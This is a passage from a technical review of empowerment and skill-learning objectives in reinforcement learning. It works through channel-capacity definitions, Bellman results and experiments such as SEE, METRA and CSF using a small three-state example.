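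empowerment of s = max over action probabilities of [mutual information between H actions and the state after them, starting from s]

The horizon, H, is the number of actions. Empowerment is a channel capacity because it is the maximum over every distribution of action sequences. A fair coin that the agent can't influence adds nothing to it, so an ordinary noisy TV doesn't attract an agent that seeks empowerment.

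In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly H steps. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. The actions determine the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state, which is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. In Belikov's example, a grid cell with four free neighbours has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits.

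### The horizon can reverse the ranking

The three-state world is deterministic, so counting the reachable states is enough to compare empowerment. In one step, the agent can reach two states from A but only one from B or C. In two steps, an agent starting at A always returns to A, while one starting at B passes through A and can end at B or C.

| Horizon | Empowerment of A | Empowerment of B and of C |
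|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two steps | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Random stopping time, γ = 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.33 bits |

Every odd horizon H gives the same values as H = 1, and every even horizon gives the same values as H = 2. Raising H from 1 to 2 to make the agent slightly more far-sighted would therefore reverse the agent's preferences between states.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* avoids a fixed horizon by stopping the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. The last row of the table uses this definition. From A, the run stops at A 53% of the time, which reveals nothing about the agent's choice, and at B or C the other 47%, which reveals the choice completely. Empowerment is lower from B because the run may stop before the agent has a choice to make.

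### Computing a channel capacity

When actions can fail, empowerment depends on both how many states the agent can reach and how reliably it can reach them. Suppose an agent at A can always reach B, but wind blows half of its attempts to reach C over to B. If the agent ends at C, it must have aimed for C, but if it ends at B, it may have aimed for either. Finding the capacity means finding the mix of the two actions that makes the final state most informative about which action the agent chose.

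The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. The first uses Bayes' rule to find how likely each action a is to have caused each outcome s′, given the current action probabilities π. The second makes an action more probable if its outcomes identify it well:

q(a | s′) = π(a) × P(s′ | a) / Σ over all actions of the same product

new π(a) ∝ exp(average over s′ of log q(a | s′))

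The agent at A starts by choosing the actions "B" and "C" equally often. If it reaches B, it chose "B" with probability 2/3 and "C" with probability 1/3, and if it reaches C, it must have chosen "C". The second formula gives "B" a weight of 0.667 and "C" a weight of √(1/3 × 1) = 0.577. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46. Further rounds lower the probability of "C" to 0.44, then 0.43, and eventually 0.40. The capacity is 0.32 bits, so the wind has removed about two thirds of the agent's control over its next state.

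Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, cite the standard guarantee for this algorithm. The algorithm converges to the true maximum from any starting distribution that gives every action some probability, and its error after N rounds is at most proportional to 1/N.

However, the algorithm needs the transition probabilities and has to run separately for every state. It also treats each action sequence as one input. With four actions there are about a million sequences of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty, so the algorithm is only practical in small worlds.

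### Sequences of actions and policies that react

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment for action sequences chosen entirely in advance, which can underestimate an agent's control. Suppose wind carries an agent into one of two rooms at random. In one room, the left door leads to a garden and the right door to a street. In the other, the doors are swapped. No fixed sequence of actions makes the garden more likely than the street, so over two steps the agent has 0 bits of empowerment. If the agent can look around before choosing a door, it can reach either place every time, which gives it 1 bit.

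*The Geometry of Empowerment* therefore replaces action sequences with policies that react to the current state. It calls each policy a skill and labels it with a vector z. Empowerment is then the maximum mutual information between z and the state where the run stops, over all sets of skills and all ways of choosing among them.

This maximum is the potential empowerment of a state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from that state. Philippe Capdepuy drew the distinction in a 2011 thesis, but later papers often use one word for both. The two objectives can have opposite optimal behaviours. On a mountain, an agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. Skills with high effective empowerment take the agent down a different trail for each z.

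Suppose that an agent in the three-state world can also stay in B indefinitely. The one-step potential empowerment is then 1 bit in A, 1 bit in B and 0 in C. The best policy for potential empowerment never goes to C, but it may go to B and never use the option to leave. An agent that maximises effective empowerment, and has one skill for each action, has to use its options, so it chooses between its two options with equal probability in both A and B.

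### A fixed reward, once somebody has computed it

Potential empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's policy or experience, so once it has been computed for each state, it is a fixed reward. In a finite MDP, some deterministic Markov policy is therefore optimal, value iteration finds it, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning applies. This makes potential empowerment a simpler objective than state entropy or prediction error, even though its definition looks more complicated.

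In the original three-state world, the one-step reward is 1 in A and 0 in B and C. The agent spends half its time in A whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, which classes empowerment as policy-dependent, also objects that mutual information doesn't add up along a path and so has no Bellman equation. This is true of the information in a whole sequence of actions. For example, the two-step empowerment of A is 0 bits, although the one-step values along the way are 1 and 0. But an agent that collects the potential empowerment of each state it visits is adding up fixed numbers, so the ordinary Bellman equation holds for their sum, even if each number is hard to compute.

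The review suggests an additive approximation that rewards varied actions and penalises unpredictable transitions. This approximation can reward choices that make no difference to where the agent ends up. If B had ten buttons that all sent the agent back to A, pressing them at random would earn 3.32 bits under the approximation, but B's empowerment would be zero.

### A Bellman equation for reward and empowerment together

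Effective empowerment does depend on the policy, so it needs a separate argument. Leibfried and colleagues supply one for the one-step version, combined with a task reward. At each step their agent receives

α × task reward + β × log(q(a | s, s′) / π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and q(a | s, s′) is the probability that an observer who saw both states would assign to that action. The second term averages to the mutual information between action and next state under the current policy. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

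A reward that changes with the policy could break the contraction proof, in which the rewards have to cancel. Leibfried and colleagues get round this by letting the agent choose q as well as π:

V(s) = max over π and q of the average of [α × task reward + β × log(q / π) + γ × V(s′)]

For fixed π and q, the reward doesn't depend on the guess at V, so it cancels and the rest of the proof works as before. The best q is the true probability given by Bayes' rule, so treating q as a free choice doesn't change the optimum. If the task reward is bounded, the optimal values provably exist and are unique, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to them. Each application contains its own Blahut–Arimoto-style loop.

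In the three-state world with a task reward of 1 in B, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent should choose B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9/β)), where the second term uses natural logarithms. This probability is 71% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.2, and it is 50% with no task reward. The optimal policy is random, as it was for state entropy, but here we can find it directly by solving a Bellman equation.

Leibfried and colleagues also consider computing empowerment beforehand and adding it to the task reward, which they note gives an ordinary MDP. The result can differ. In the same example, A now gives a fixed bonus that the agent collects equally often under every policy, so only the task reward matters and the agent should always choose B.

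They adapted both versions to simulated robots, using neural networks in place of exact values. They report that the agents did better than standard methods early in training and about as well at the end. The proofs do not cover the neural-network versions, and they apply to one-step mutual information summed over time, not to the influence of a long sequence of actions on a distant state.

### Which states score high

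Knowing that a deterministic policy is optimal doesn't tell a designer where the agent will go. Researchers have long suspected that states with high empowerment are central in some sense, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a version of this. The potential empowerment of a state is the radius of the polytope of occupancies that the agent can achieve from there:

potential empowerment = min over q of [max over achievable occupancies p of the KL divergence from p to q]

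The distribution q that achieves the minimum is the centre, the point whose furthest achievable occupancy is as near as possible. From A in the three-state world, the polytope is a line segment between "always B" and "always C". Its centre is the occupancy of the coin toss, and the KL divergence from either end to the centre is 0.47 bits, which matches the table. (The best skills also sit at corners of the polytope, a point that matters for skill learning.)

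A state can be central in this sense without being in the middle of the map. In one of the paper's grid worlds, an agent started at the bottom of a hallway with a key at the top. The key gave access to otherwise closed regions. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room, because no state without the key offers as many distinguishable futures.

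Empowerment, too, depends on the horizon. In a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow door, the door and the middle of each room had high empowerment at a discount factor of 0.5, but only the door did at 0.95.

The paper counts attempts to explain why doors attract the agent. Suppose an agent can reach four places, each with its own skill. It needs four attempts on average to reach a given place if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right skill. Potential empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of the number of attempts, here log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. At a door between two rooms, committing to a direction saves many attempts.

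### Whether empowered agents are ready for tasks

Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani conjectured in 2014 that empowerment produces behaviour useful for many different goals. *The Geometry of Empowerment* tests a precise form of this idea. An agent first learns a set of skills without a task. It then receives a random reward for each state, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and picks the skill that best suits those rewards. If the world is finite and the reward distribution is the same for every state, the agent's average reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and outcomes, measured in nats.

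For A in the three-state world, with one skill for B and one for C, this guarantees an average of at least 0.16 when the rewards have the variance of 3 that the theorem requires for three states. The actual average is 0.46, so the guarantee holds but is loose.

Empowerment also doesn't reliably rank states by the reward an agent can expect from them. Suppose one starting state lets the agent reach either of two places with certainty. Another lets it choose any of three places, but it reaches the chosen place only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. Yet if the rewards at these places have a variance of 1, the agent can expect 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second. Empowerment ranks the first state higher, even though the third option in the second state adds more expected reward than the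 unreliability takes away.

The paper proves stronger negative results for two other cases. In continuous spaces, a state can have unlimited empowerment and be almost useless for any smooth reward. For example, a robot arm that can hold a thousand distinguishable positions within one millimetre has about 10 bits of empowerment, but the choice between those positions will seldom matter for a task. If the likely tasks concern only certain parts of the world, an agent may have no control over those parts despite having a great deal over the rest. The conjecture therefore holds only in finite worlds where the designer knows nothing about the tasks.

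Measuring empowerment can still be informative. MATS, a research programme, summarises a method called EELMA that estimates the effective empowerment of language-model agents from their conversations and web browsing. The estimates correlated strongly with average task performance, but this doesn't establish that rewarding an agent for empowerment would improve its performance.

### Two policies that train each other

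Until recently, researchers had maximised potential empowerment only in small or simple environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise it in larger ones. The experiments use the definitions from *The Geometry of Empowerment*, which has many of the same authors. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies at once, one that learns skills and one that looks for good places to start them.

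In each episode, the second policy acts for the first 100 steps. The algorithm then draws a random vector z, and the skill policy follows z for the rest of the episode. Meanwhile a classifier learns to guess z from the state where the skill started and a later state. The skill policy's reward is

log(classifier's probability of z / probability of z before seeing the outcome)

In the three-state world, one skill might go to B and the other to C. Whenever the agent is in B or C, the classifier can identify the skill, so the reward is 1 bit. When the agent is back in A, the classifier can't identify the skill, so the reward is zero. The discounted average reward starting from A is 0.53 bits, which is the exact potential empowerment if the starting moment is excluded, as in this paper's definition.

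If the skills or the classifier are worse than the best possible, the average is lower. It can't be higher, which gives a chain of bounds:

average value of the skills from s ≤ effective empowerment at s ≤ potential empowerment of s

The second policy's reward is the left-hand side, estimated from eight random skills, so the policy learns to go where the agent already has many distinguishable skills.

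Ji and colleagues prove that the mutual information between skills and outcomes never falls from one round to the next if the classifier is perfect and each policy update is an exact improvement. As they acknowledge, neither condition holds with neural networks. Even when both hold, the theorem doesn't ensure that training reaches the maximum. If both skills in the three-state world go to B, the classifier can't tell them apart, and every visit to B gives a reward of zero. Unless the classifier happens to assign one skill a higher probability at C, neither skill would get a higher reward by going there. The mutual information can then stay at zero forever without contradicting the theorem.

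The second policy also loses the advantage of a fixed reward. Its reward in a state rises whenever the agent learns new skills there, so the values it learned earlier become outdated. SEE also gives a low score to a state with many options if the agent has not yet learned to use them, because the estimate, unlike the exact quantity, depends on the agent's behaviour.

### What the trained agents did

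Ji and colleagues tested SEE on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a walled arena with a ball; on a robot gripper with three cubes, in the BuilderBench environment; and on a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. In each case they gave the classifier only selected variables, so only changes in those variables counted as influence. The policies still received full observations.

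| Environment | Variables that counted | Where the agent went first | What its skills did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | all 42, including joints, position and ball | the middle of the arena | walked off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | the ball's position (2) | to the ball | kicked and dribbled it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | the cubes' positions (9) | behind the cubes | knocked them in different directions |
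| Crafter | the inventory (12) | gathered materials and made tools | built, mined and crafted |

Training took 500 million steps in each version of Ant and 100 million in BuilderBench. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training. Two earlier empowerment methods, VIM and LatentGCE, did much worse. Agents trained with either method barely moved in Ant and didn't reliably approach the ball in AntSoccer. In BuilderBench they disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. No full version of the code for either method was public, so Ji and colleagues had to write or complete it, and some of the difference may come from their implementation.

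In Crafter, the agent observes 1,345 numbers and has 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. After a billion steps, SEE reached seven or eight achievements per episode without any reward for them. The best earlier result that Ji and colleagues cite for an agent trained on intrinsic rewards is about 5.5 for the same number of steps. This comparison somewhat favours SEE, because it trained its classifier by copying game states and running extra skills from them, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the official count.

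Some of the behaviour looked purposeful. Agents made a crafting table and used it to make tools, and they dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training, they surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables, forming a "house" that protected them from the enemies that appear at night. Ji and colleagues show examples of placed tiles from all five training runs, but don't report how often the agents built these houses.

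They explain the agent's survival by pointing out that a dead agent controls nothing. But any reward that is positive at each step and stops at death would have a similar effect. They also trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to craft tools, so empowerment explains the crafting better than it explains the survival.

It is also unclear how far the Crafter results come from maximising empowerment. The algorithm has to subtract a normalising term to turn the classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Without that term, the skill values are no longer lower bounds on empowerment, but the agent explores more. SEE leaves the term out for the first 30% of training, phases it in over the next 50%, and applies it in full only for the last 20%. Agents trained without the term reached more than nine achievements, far more than agents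 trained with it throughout. The most successful agents in Crafter were therefore not the ones whose objective was closest to empowerment. The houses appeared early, so they may also date from the period without the term.

### How far the choice of variables decides the behaviour

Ant and AntSoccer use the same arena, robot and algorithm, with slightly different starting positions. When the objective covered all 42 variables, the robot went to the middle and could ignore the ball. It went to the ball when the objective covered only the ball's position. A designer who chooses the ball specifies what matters, much as a task reward would, but not what the agent should do with the ball.

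In Crafter, Ji and colleagues chose the inventory because an agent with control over its own health and hunger might learn to make itself ill. This choice makes some of the findings less surprising, because gathering, crafting, and placing a plant or a table all change the inventory directly. In one episode they describe in detail, the agent unlocked nine kinds of achievement. Seven (wood, stone, a table, a furnace, a sword, a pickaxe and a tree) added items to the inventory or removed them. The other two were waking up after sleep and defeating an enemy. The order in which the agent learned these things, and its use of the materials for shelter, still came from training. But the experiments don't show that an agent with influence over everything in Crafter would gather resources.

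A small change to the three-state world illustrates what can go wrong if every variable counts towards empowerment. Suppose C has a dial with sixteen settings, and the agent turns it to a setting of its choice as it leaves. The one-step empowerment of C is then 4 bits, against 1 bit for A, and the optimal policy is to go to C on every trip, even if the dial controls nothing else in the world. The dial attracts an empowerment seeker much as a noisy TV attracts a prediction-error agent, but because it is controllable rather than unpredictable.

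Learning which variables to use would solve only part of this problem. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) shows that agents trained on empowerment learn representations that leave out features irrelevant to control. Such representations would exclude a random coin but not the dial, which the agent controls.

In continuous spaces, the precision of the variables also matters. An unrestricted classifier can learn to recognise skills from tiny twitches, so the estimated empowerment rises while the robot hardly moves. To prevent this, SEE restricts the form of the classifier and adds random noise to its input states, which hides differences smaller than the noise. A more flexible classifier gave a higher estimate in Ant but worse behaviour, and in AntSoccer the ball reached only 280 squares instead of 539. The designer's choice of noise and classifier therefore partly determines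 what counts as a different outcome.

Ji and colleagues also credit Aly Lidayan and others (2025) with the idea that empowerment explains how children explore. They note that this earlier work did not train agents from scratch to maximise empowerment in an open-ended world. Ji and colleagues train such agents, but do not compare them with people.

### Several agents at once

When several agents share a world, what one of them can achieve depends on what the others do. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the actions of the others as interference on each agent's channel. To make the calculation manageable, they assume that actions cause small disturbances with proportional effects, that the agents choose them from normal distributions of limited size, and that each agent sees its future through a slightly noisy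 sensor. With a single variable, an agent's empowerment is then

½ log₂(1 + variance the agent can cause / variance from noise and other agents)

An agent that can cause three times as much variance as the noise has 1 bit of empowerment. If another agent's actions double the effective noise, the first agent's empowerment falls to 0.66 bits.

Each agent in turn adjusts its action probabilities to get the most information through its channel, treating the others' current choices as fixed. The process stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its empowerment by changing its own probabilities. Under certain conditions this equilibrium is unique, and every starting point leads to it. Each agent's empowerment is then again a fixed function of the state, but the state is now the joint state of all the agents. No single agent controls that state, so the theorems about optimal policies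 in an MDP don't apply directly. Shah and colleagues have each agent choose the action that would give it the highest empowerment at the next step if the others did nothing, rather than solving the long-term game.

In one experiment, a tendon joined two pendulums, each controlled by its own agent. When one agent was stronger, it came to dominate the other, and agents of similar strength cooperated, though neither behaviour was rewarded. Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic agent, which chooses actions to increase another agent's empowerment instead of its own.

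The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents in the Vicsek model, a simple model of collective motion in which agents usually end up moving in the same direction. When each agent sought its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands that moved in opposite directions. In 2019, Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner had used a closely related objective, under which each agent tried to keep as many different future views open as possible, and their agents stayed together and aligned. Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of sensor matters, since Charlesworth and Turner's agents counted distinct views, while their own agents measured influence on their own future states. The two studies also used different models of movement and different ways of choosing actions, so the sensor may not explain the whole difference.

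## Learning distinguishable skills without a task

The SEE algorithm learns skills to find states with many options. Most earlier skill-learning methods instead aim to give an agent a set of behaviours before it has a task. Aubret and colleagues explain that a second policy can later choose a skill, such as "go to the door", instead of a single movement. This policy makes far fewer decisions, so learning has to pass a delayed reward back through fewer steps.

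In most of these methods, as in SEE, the policy receives a random code z that is fixed for each episode, and the reward depends on how well a classifier can guess the code from the states the agent visits. The agent therefore does best if each code leads it to states it doesn't visit under the other codes. The objective is the mutual information between code and state, and its maximum is the potential empowerment of the starting state.

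### A reward that needs a classifier

Mutual information is the average of log(p(z | s) / p(z)), where p(z) is the probability of drawing code z and p(z | s) is its probability given that the agent is in state s. This can't serve directly as a fixed reward, because p(z | s) depends on the policy. If the skills change, the same state becomes evidence for a different code. Skill-learning methods therefore replace p(z | s) with the classifier's estimate, q(z | s). Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

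mutual information = average of log(q(z | s) / p(z)) + average over s of KL divergence from p(z | s) to q(z | s)

The last term is never negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the mutual information, known as the variational bound. The algorithm fits the classifier to recent data, then holds it fixed and trains the policy with log(q(z | s) / p(z)) as an ordinary reward. It repeats these two steps.

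In the three-state world, the two skills from the SEE example, one for B and one for C, have equally likely codes. With a perfect classifier, the reward is 1 bit in B and C and zero in A, so the long-run average is 0.5 bits, which is the true mutual information. With discounting at γ = 0.9, it was 0.47 bits. If the classifier gives the right code a probability of only 0.75 in B and C, the average reward falls to 0.29 bits, although the skills are just as distinct.

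A loose bound can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the second skill is the first to enter some new state, and the untrained classifier gives that skill a probability of only 0.1 there. The reward is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits, even though the state would identify the skill perfectly once the classifier had learned about it. The policy may learn to avoid the state before that happens. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) point out another source of error, which is that classifiers usually train on stored experience from many past policies and so estimate how the agent used to behave.

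Training may not find the best skills even with a perfect classifier, and SEE could get stuck with two skills that both went to B. This can happen because, for fixed code probabilities, mutual information is a convex function of the skills' occupancies, and climbing a convex function can end at a poor local maximum or never leave its starting point.

### Optimal skills lie at the corners

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, set these difficulties aside and ask which skills would be best. In their idealised model, every possible policy is a candidate, and the algorithm only assigns each one a probability. The skills are the policies given a probability above zero. Mutual information is concave in these probabilities, so every local maximum is also a global maximum.

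Each candidate is a point in the polytope of achievable state occupancies. The mutual information is the average distance of the skills from their own average, measured by KL divergence:

mutual information = Σ p(z) × KL divergence from skill z's occupancy to the average occupancy

If "always B" and "always C" are equally likely, their average occupancy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the same as the coin toss's. Each skill is 0.5 bits from this average. The coin toss is 0 bits from it, so giving the coin toss a third of the probability would lower the mutual information from 0.5 to 0.33 bits. A skill that chose B three times out of four would be only 0.09 bits from the average.

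Eysenbach and colleagues prove that optimal skills lie at corners of the polytope. A skill anywhere else is a mixture of corners. Splitting that skill's probability among those corners in the same proportions leaves the average occupancy unchanged but moves the skills further from that average, so the mutual information rises. Every corner is optimal for some reward that depends only on the state, so every skill learned this way is the best policy for some task.

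They also prove that all the skills are equally far from the average occupancy, and that no other policy is further away. Suppose the code for "always B" has a probability of 0.7. Then "always B" is 0.26 bits from the average and "always C" is 0.87 bits from it. The mutual information is 0.44 bits, and moving probability to "always C" raises it until the two distances are equal.

### Which optimal policies the skills leave out

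Equal distances limit the number of distinct skills. In a world with S states, the average occupancy has S − 1 free numbers, because the shares must add up to 1, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation setting its distance equal to the common one, so S skills are enough to fix all S unknowns. A further skill would satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that there are at most S distinct skills, barring such a coincidence in the positions of the corners.

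Even when they do line up, no more than S skills are needed. Any average of points in this space is also an average of at most S of them, and since all the skills are equally far from that average, the smaller set has the same mutual information.

A world with S states and A actions can have up to A^S corners. With ten states and four actions, that is about a million, and the skills cover at most ten of them. Codes beyond this limit only produce duplicate skills, although researchers had argued that larger or continuous codes would let an agent learn more skills, perhaps infinitely many.

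Skills can miss an optimal policy even below the limit. For example, the three-state world could have a fourth state, D, from which the agent must also return to A. The agent can reach D only by jumping, and it has two unreliable ways to jump.

| Action at A | Where it leads | Probability as a skill | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | B | 3/9 | 0.58 bits |
| Go to C | C | 4/9 | 0.58 bits |
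| First jump | D 50%, B 50% | 2/9 | 0.58 bits |
| Second jump | D 30%, C 70% | 0 | 0.44 bits |

All four policies are corners, but the second jump is too close to the average to become a skill. If a task gives a reward of 1 in D and 0.5 in C, the second jump earns 0.65 per trip and the best learned skill earns 0.5, so an agent that only chooses among its skills can't find the best policy. Most practical methods give every code the same probability. With nine codes, the optimum would then be four copies of "go to C", three of "go to B" and two of the first jump.

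This example also shows that skill learning differs from maximising state entropy. An agent that maximises state entropy visits D on one trip in three, whereas an agent following the learned skills visits it on one trip in nine, averaged over the skills. Mutual information equals the entropy of the average occupancy minus the average entropy of the individual skills, so it penalises a jump for being unreliable.

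Eysenbach and colleagues know of no practical algorithm that finds every corner. They tried including actions in the mutual information, which raises the limit on the number of skills to S × A, but in their example the skills still covered only three of the six corners of the state polytope. Training a separate policy to seek each state-action pair also fails, because those policies might not include the best one for a reward that two states share.

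### The average skill as a starting point

The main theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues concerns the average occupancy of the skills. An agent chooses a starting occupancy ρ before it knows its task, and an adversary then chooses any reward for each state. The agent moves to a new occupancy ρ′, which it chooses to minimise

cost = (best achievable return − return of ρ′) + KL divergence from ρ′ to ρ

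The term in brackets is the agent's regret, and the divergence represents the effort of adapting. The theorem shows that the starting point with the lowest worst-case total of the two is the average occupancy of the optimal skills, and that this total equals the skills' mutual information.

The proof first fixes the reward r. The best ρ′ then gives each state a share proportional to ρ(s) × exp(r(s)), which reduces the loss to the best achievable return minus log Σ ρ(s) exp(r(s)). Next, the adversary picks a target occupancy ρ⁺ and, among the rewards for which ρ⁺ is optimal, the one that maximises the loss. This reward is log(ρ⁺(s) / ρ(s)) plus any constant, and substituting it leaves only the KL divergence from ρ⁺ to ρ. The adversary will choose the furthest target, so the agent should start at the centre of the polytope. The worst-case loss is then the polytope's radius, which is the maximum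 mutual information, as it was for potential empowerment.

In the three-state world, the centre is the coin toss and the worst-case cost is 0.5 bits. That cost rises to 0.87 bits if the agent starts by choosing B 70% of the time, and it is infinite if the agent starts with "always B", because ρ then gives C no share.

The first step of the proof overlooks the requirement that the best ρ′ be achievable. With a reward of 1 in B, the formula would have the agent spend 35% of its time in A, but every policy spends half its time there. The theorem still holds because the agent can always move straight to the adversary's target and incur only the divergence, so the restriction can't raise the worst-case loss. Under the worst reward, the formula gives that same target, which is achievable.

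### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem depends heavily on its measure of adaptation. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this measure corresponds to a single idealised learning step taken directly in the space of occupancies, which they describe as somewhat unrealistic. A real agent changes its policy's parameters and has to gather data to find out which changes help.

The two kinds of effort can differ greatly. Changing from the coin toss to "always B" alters one probability and shifts the agent's occupancy by 0.5 bits. If B and C were each the entrance to a corridor of nine states, the same policy change would shift it by 0.9 bits. Conversely, an agent may need to change many actions to make a small difference to its occupancy.

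The results also cover only rewards that depend on the state. If two actions at A both led to B but one used less energy, they would produce the same state occupancy, and keeping both would not improve the skill-learning objective. A designer can extend the theorem to rewards that depend on actions by including the previous action in the state, but the agent may then learn skills that differ only in how they reach the same places.

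Finally, the theorem assumes exact optimisation with a separate policy for every skill, whereas practical methods use one neural network for all of them. Eysenbach and colleagues note that such a network may be unable to represent some occupancies, which could leave holes in the polytope or split it in two. They leave open how this affects the number of skills and their average.

### Why trained skills often stay close to home

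An exact skill learner would visit every state it can reach. If its skills never visited some reachable state, a policy that went there would be infinitely far from their average and would have to become a skill. But in practice, *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) reports that methods based on mutual information often learn simple, static behaviours that cover little of the environment.

They attribute this to KL divergence, which doesn't depend on how far apart two states are. With two codes, the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit. A robot that leans left for one code and right for the other gets almost the full bit if the classifier can tell the postures apart, and walking ten metres in each direction would add almost nothing. The exact optimum avoids this problem because it has as many codes as necessary.

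METRA replaces KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It measures the distance between two states by the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. The algorithm learns a map φ that places each state in a space with a few dimensions, and treats the code z as a direction in that space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

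(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

subject to the constraint that states one step apart are at most 1 apart on the map. Over an episode the intermediate positions cancel, leaving the distance travelled in direction z. An agent in the middle of a corridor, 50 steps from either end, can earn up to 50 by walking to the right end and only 1 by taking a single step. Park and colleagues describe METRA as the first unsupervised method to discover varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid using camera images.

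### Whether METRA left mutual information behind

Zheng and colleagues argue that mutual information explains most of METRA's success. They first show that the algorithm doesn't enforce its constraint for every pair of neighbouring states. It uses a single penalty weight for all pairs, so only the average squared distance has to stay within 1. After 20 million steps with Ant, the average was 0.9884, but some individual distances were above 1.

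They then compare METRA's objective for learning the map with a standard lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions:

average of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z − average of log(average over random codes z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′))

The first term rewards movement in the direction of the agent's own code, and the second penalises movement that would also fit other codes. METRA's distance penalty is a second-order approximation of the second term, so METRA learns its map by approximately maximising mutual information.

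But the policy's reward contains only the first term. Suppose the map is one-dimensional and the codes are +1 and −1. If the agent moves a distance of 1 in the right direction, the two terms together give 0.57 nats. If it moves 3, they give 0.69, and no distance can give more than ln 2 (about 0.693), because the classifier already gives the correct code a probability close to 1. With the first term alone, the rewards are 1 and 3, so the agent always gains by moving further.

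Zheng and colleagues interpret the policy's reward as a lower bound on a difference between two mutual informations, known as an information bottleneck. Their derivation uses several approximations, and for a continuous map one of the two quantities is infinite if taken literally. The experiments are better evidence. On Ant, with ten random seeds per variant, they counted how many different positions the robot visited:

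- Replacing METRA's objective for the map with the mutual-information bound did not reduce performance.
- Putting the second term back into the policy's reward, in their own version of the algorithm, stopped the agent from discovering skills.
- Replacing the product of movement and code with any of three other formulas ruined performance.

Their version, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns the map from the bound directly. It predicts the agent's future movement on the map, which it can multiply by any code, instead of making the usual single estimate of future reward. CSF performed about as well as METRA across six simulated control tasks, with each method ahead on some. Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how CSF would scale to environments with many objects, randomness or partial observability.

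The second experiment weakens their case for mutual information. An agent that maximised the bound itself failed, while the successful agents had a reward that keeps growing with distance, roughly as Park and colleagues called for. The geometric results therefore apply only partly to METRA and CSF. For a fixed map and code, the reward depends only on the transition, so some deterministic policy is still optimal for each code. The proofs of equal distances and of a limit on the number of skills don't apply, because they assume the policy maximises mutual information.

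### What the classifier learns about the world

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* uses the corner result to work out what an agent learns about its environment as a by-product of learning skills. Its classifier predicts the code from a starting state and a later state, and summarises each separately. The summary of the starting state, called the forward representation, groups states that offer the same control over the future. The summary of the later state, called the backward representation, groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. The theory assumes that both summaries keep only what helps to identify the code.

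Suppose the three-state world has two versions of A, and the agent returns to either at random. In one version, the left button leads to B and the right button to C, and in the other the buttons are swapped. A skill that always pressed the left button would go to B half the time and to C half the time. It would lie at the average, not at a corner, so it gets no probability. The optimal skills press whichever button leads to their own destination, and the forward representation treats the two versions of A as the same state. (If the agent never returned to one of the versions, its choice of button there would make no difference to the objective.)

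Two situations can have the same backward representation but different forward ones. For example, an agent may reach a spot beside a door in the same way whether the door is locked or open, but it can do more from there if the door is open. Most existing methods use one representation for both. In a small example with an exact solution, forcing the two representations to match reduced the empowerment of one state from 0.69 to 0.

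The paper also proves that at least one optimal set of skills ignores every feature that neither responds to the agent nor affects what it can control. Other optimal sets may react to such noise, so the proof that representations exclude it also assumes that the agent prefers the policies whose actions depend least on the state. The experiments added random, uncontrollable variables to a maze, to Ant and to a simulated kitchen seen through a camera. The learned representations responded about a thousand times more strongly to the real variables than to the noise. Agents that later trained on a task did much better with these representations than with the raw, noisy observations.

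These experiments used METRA, which the paper treats as equivalent to maximising mutual information, based on an analysis by Zheng and colleagues. But they found that the equivalence is approximate and holds only for the map, while the policy has a different objective. The results are good evidence that METRA's representations ignore noise, but they do not directly test the theory of optimal skills.

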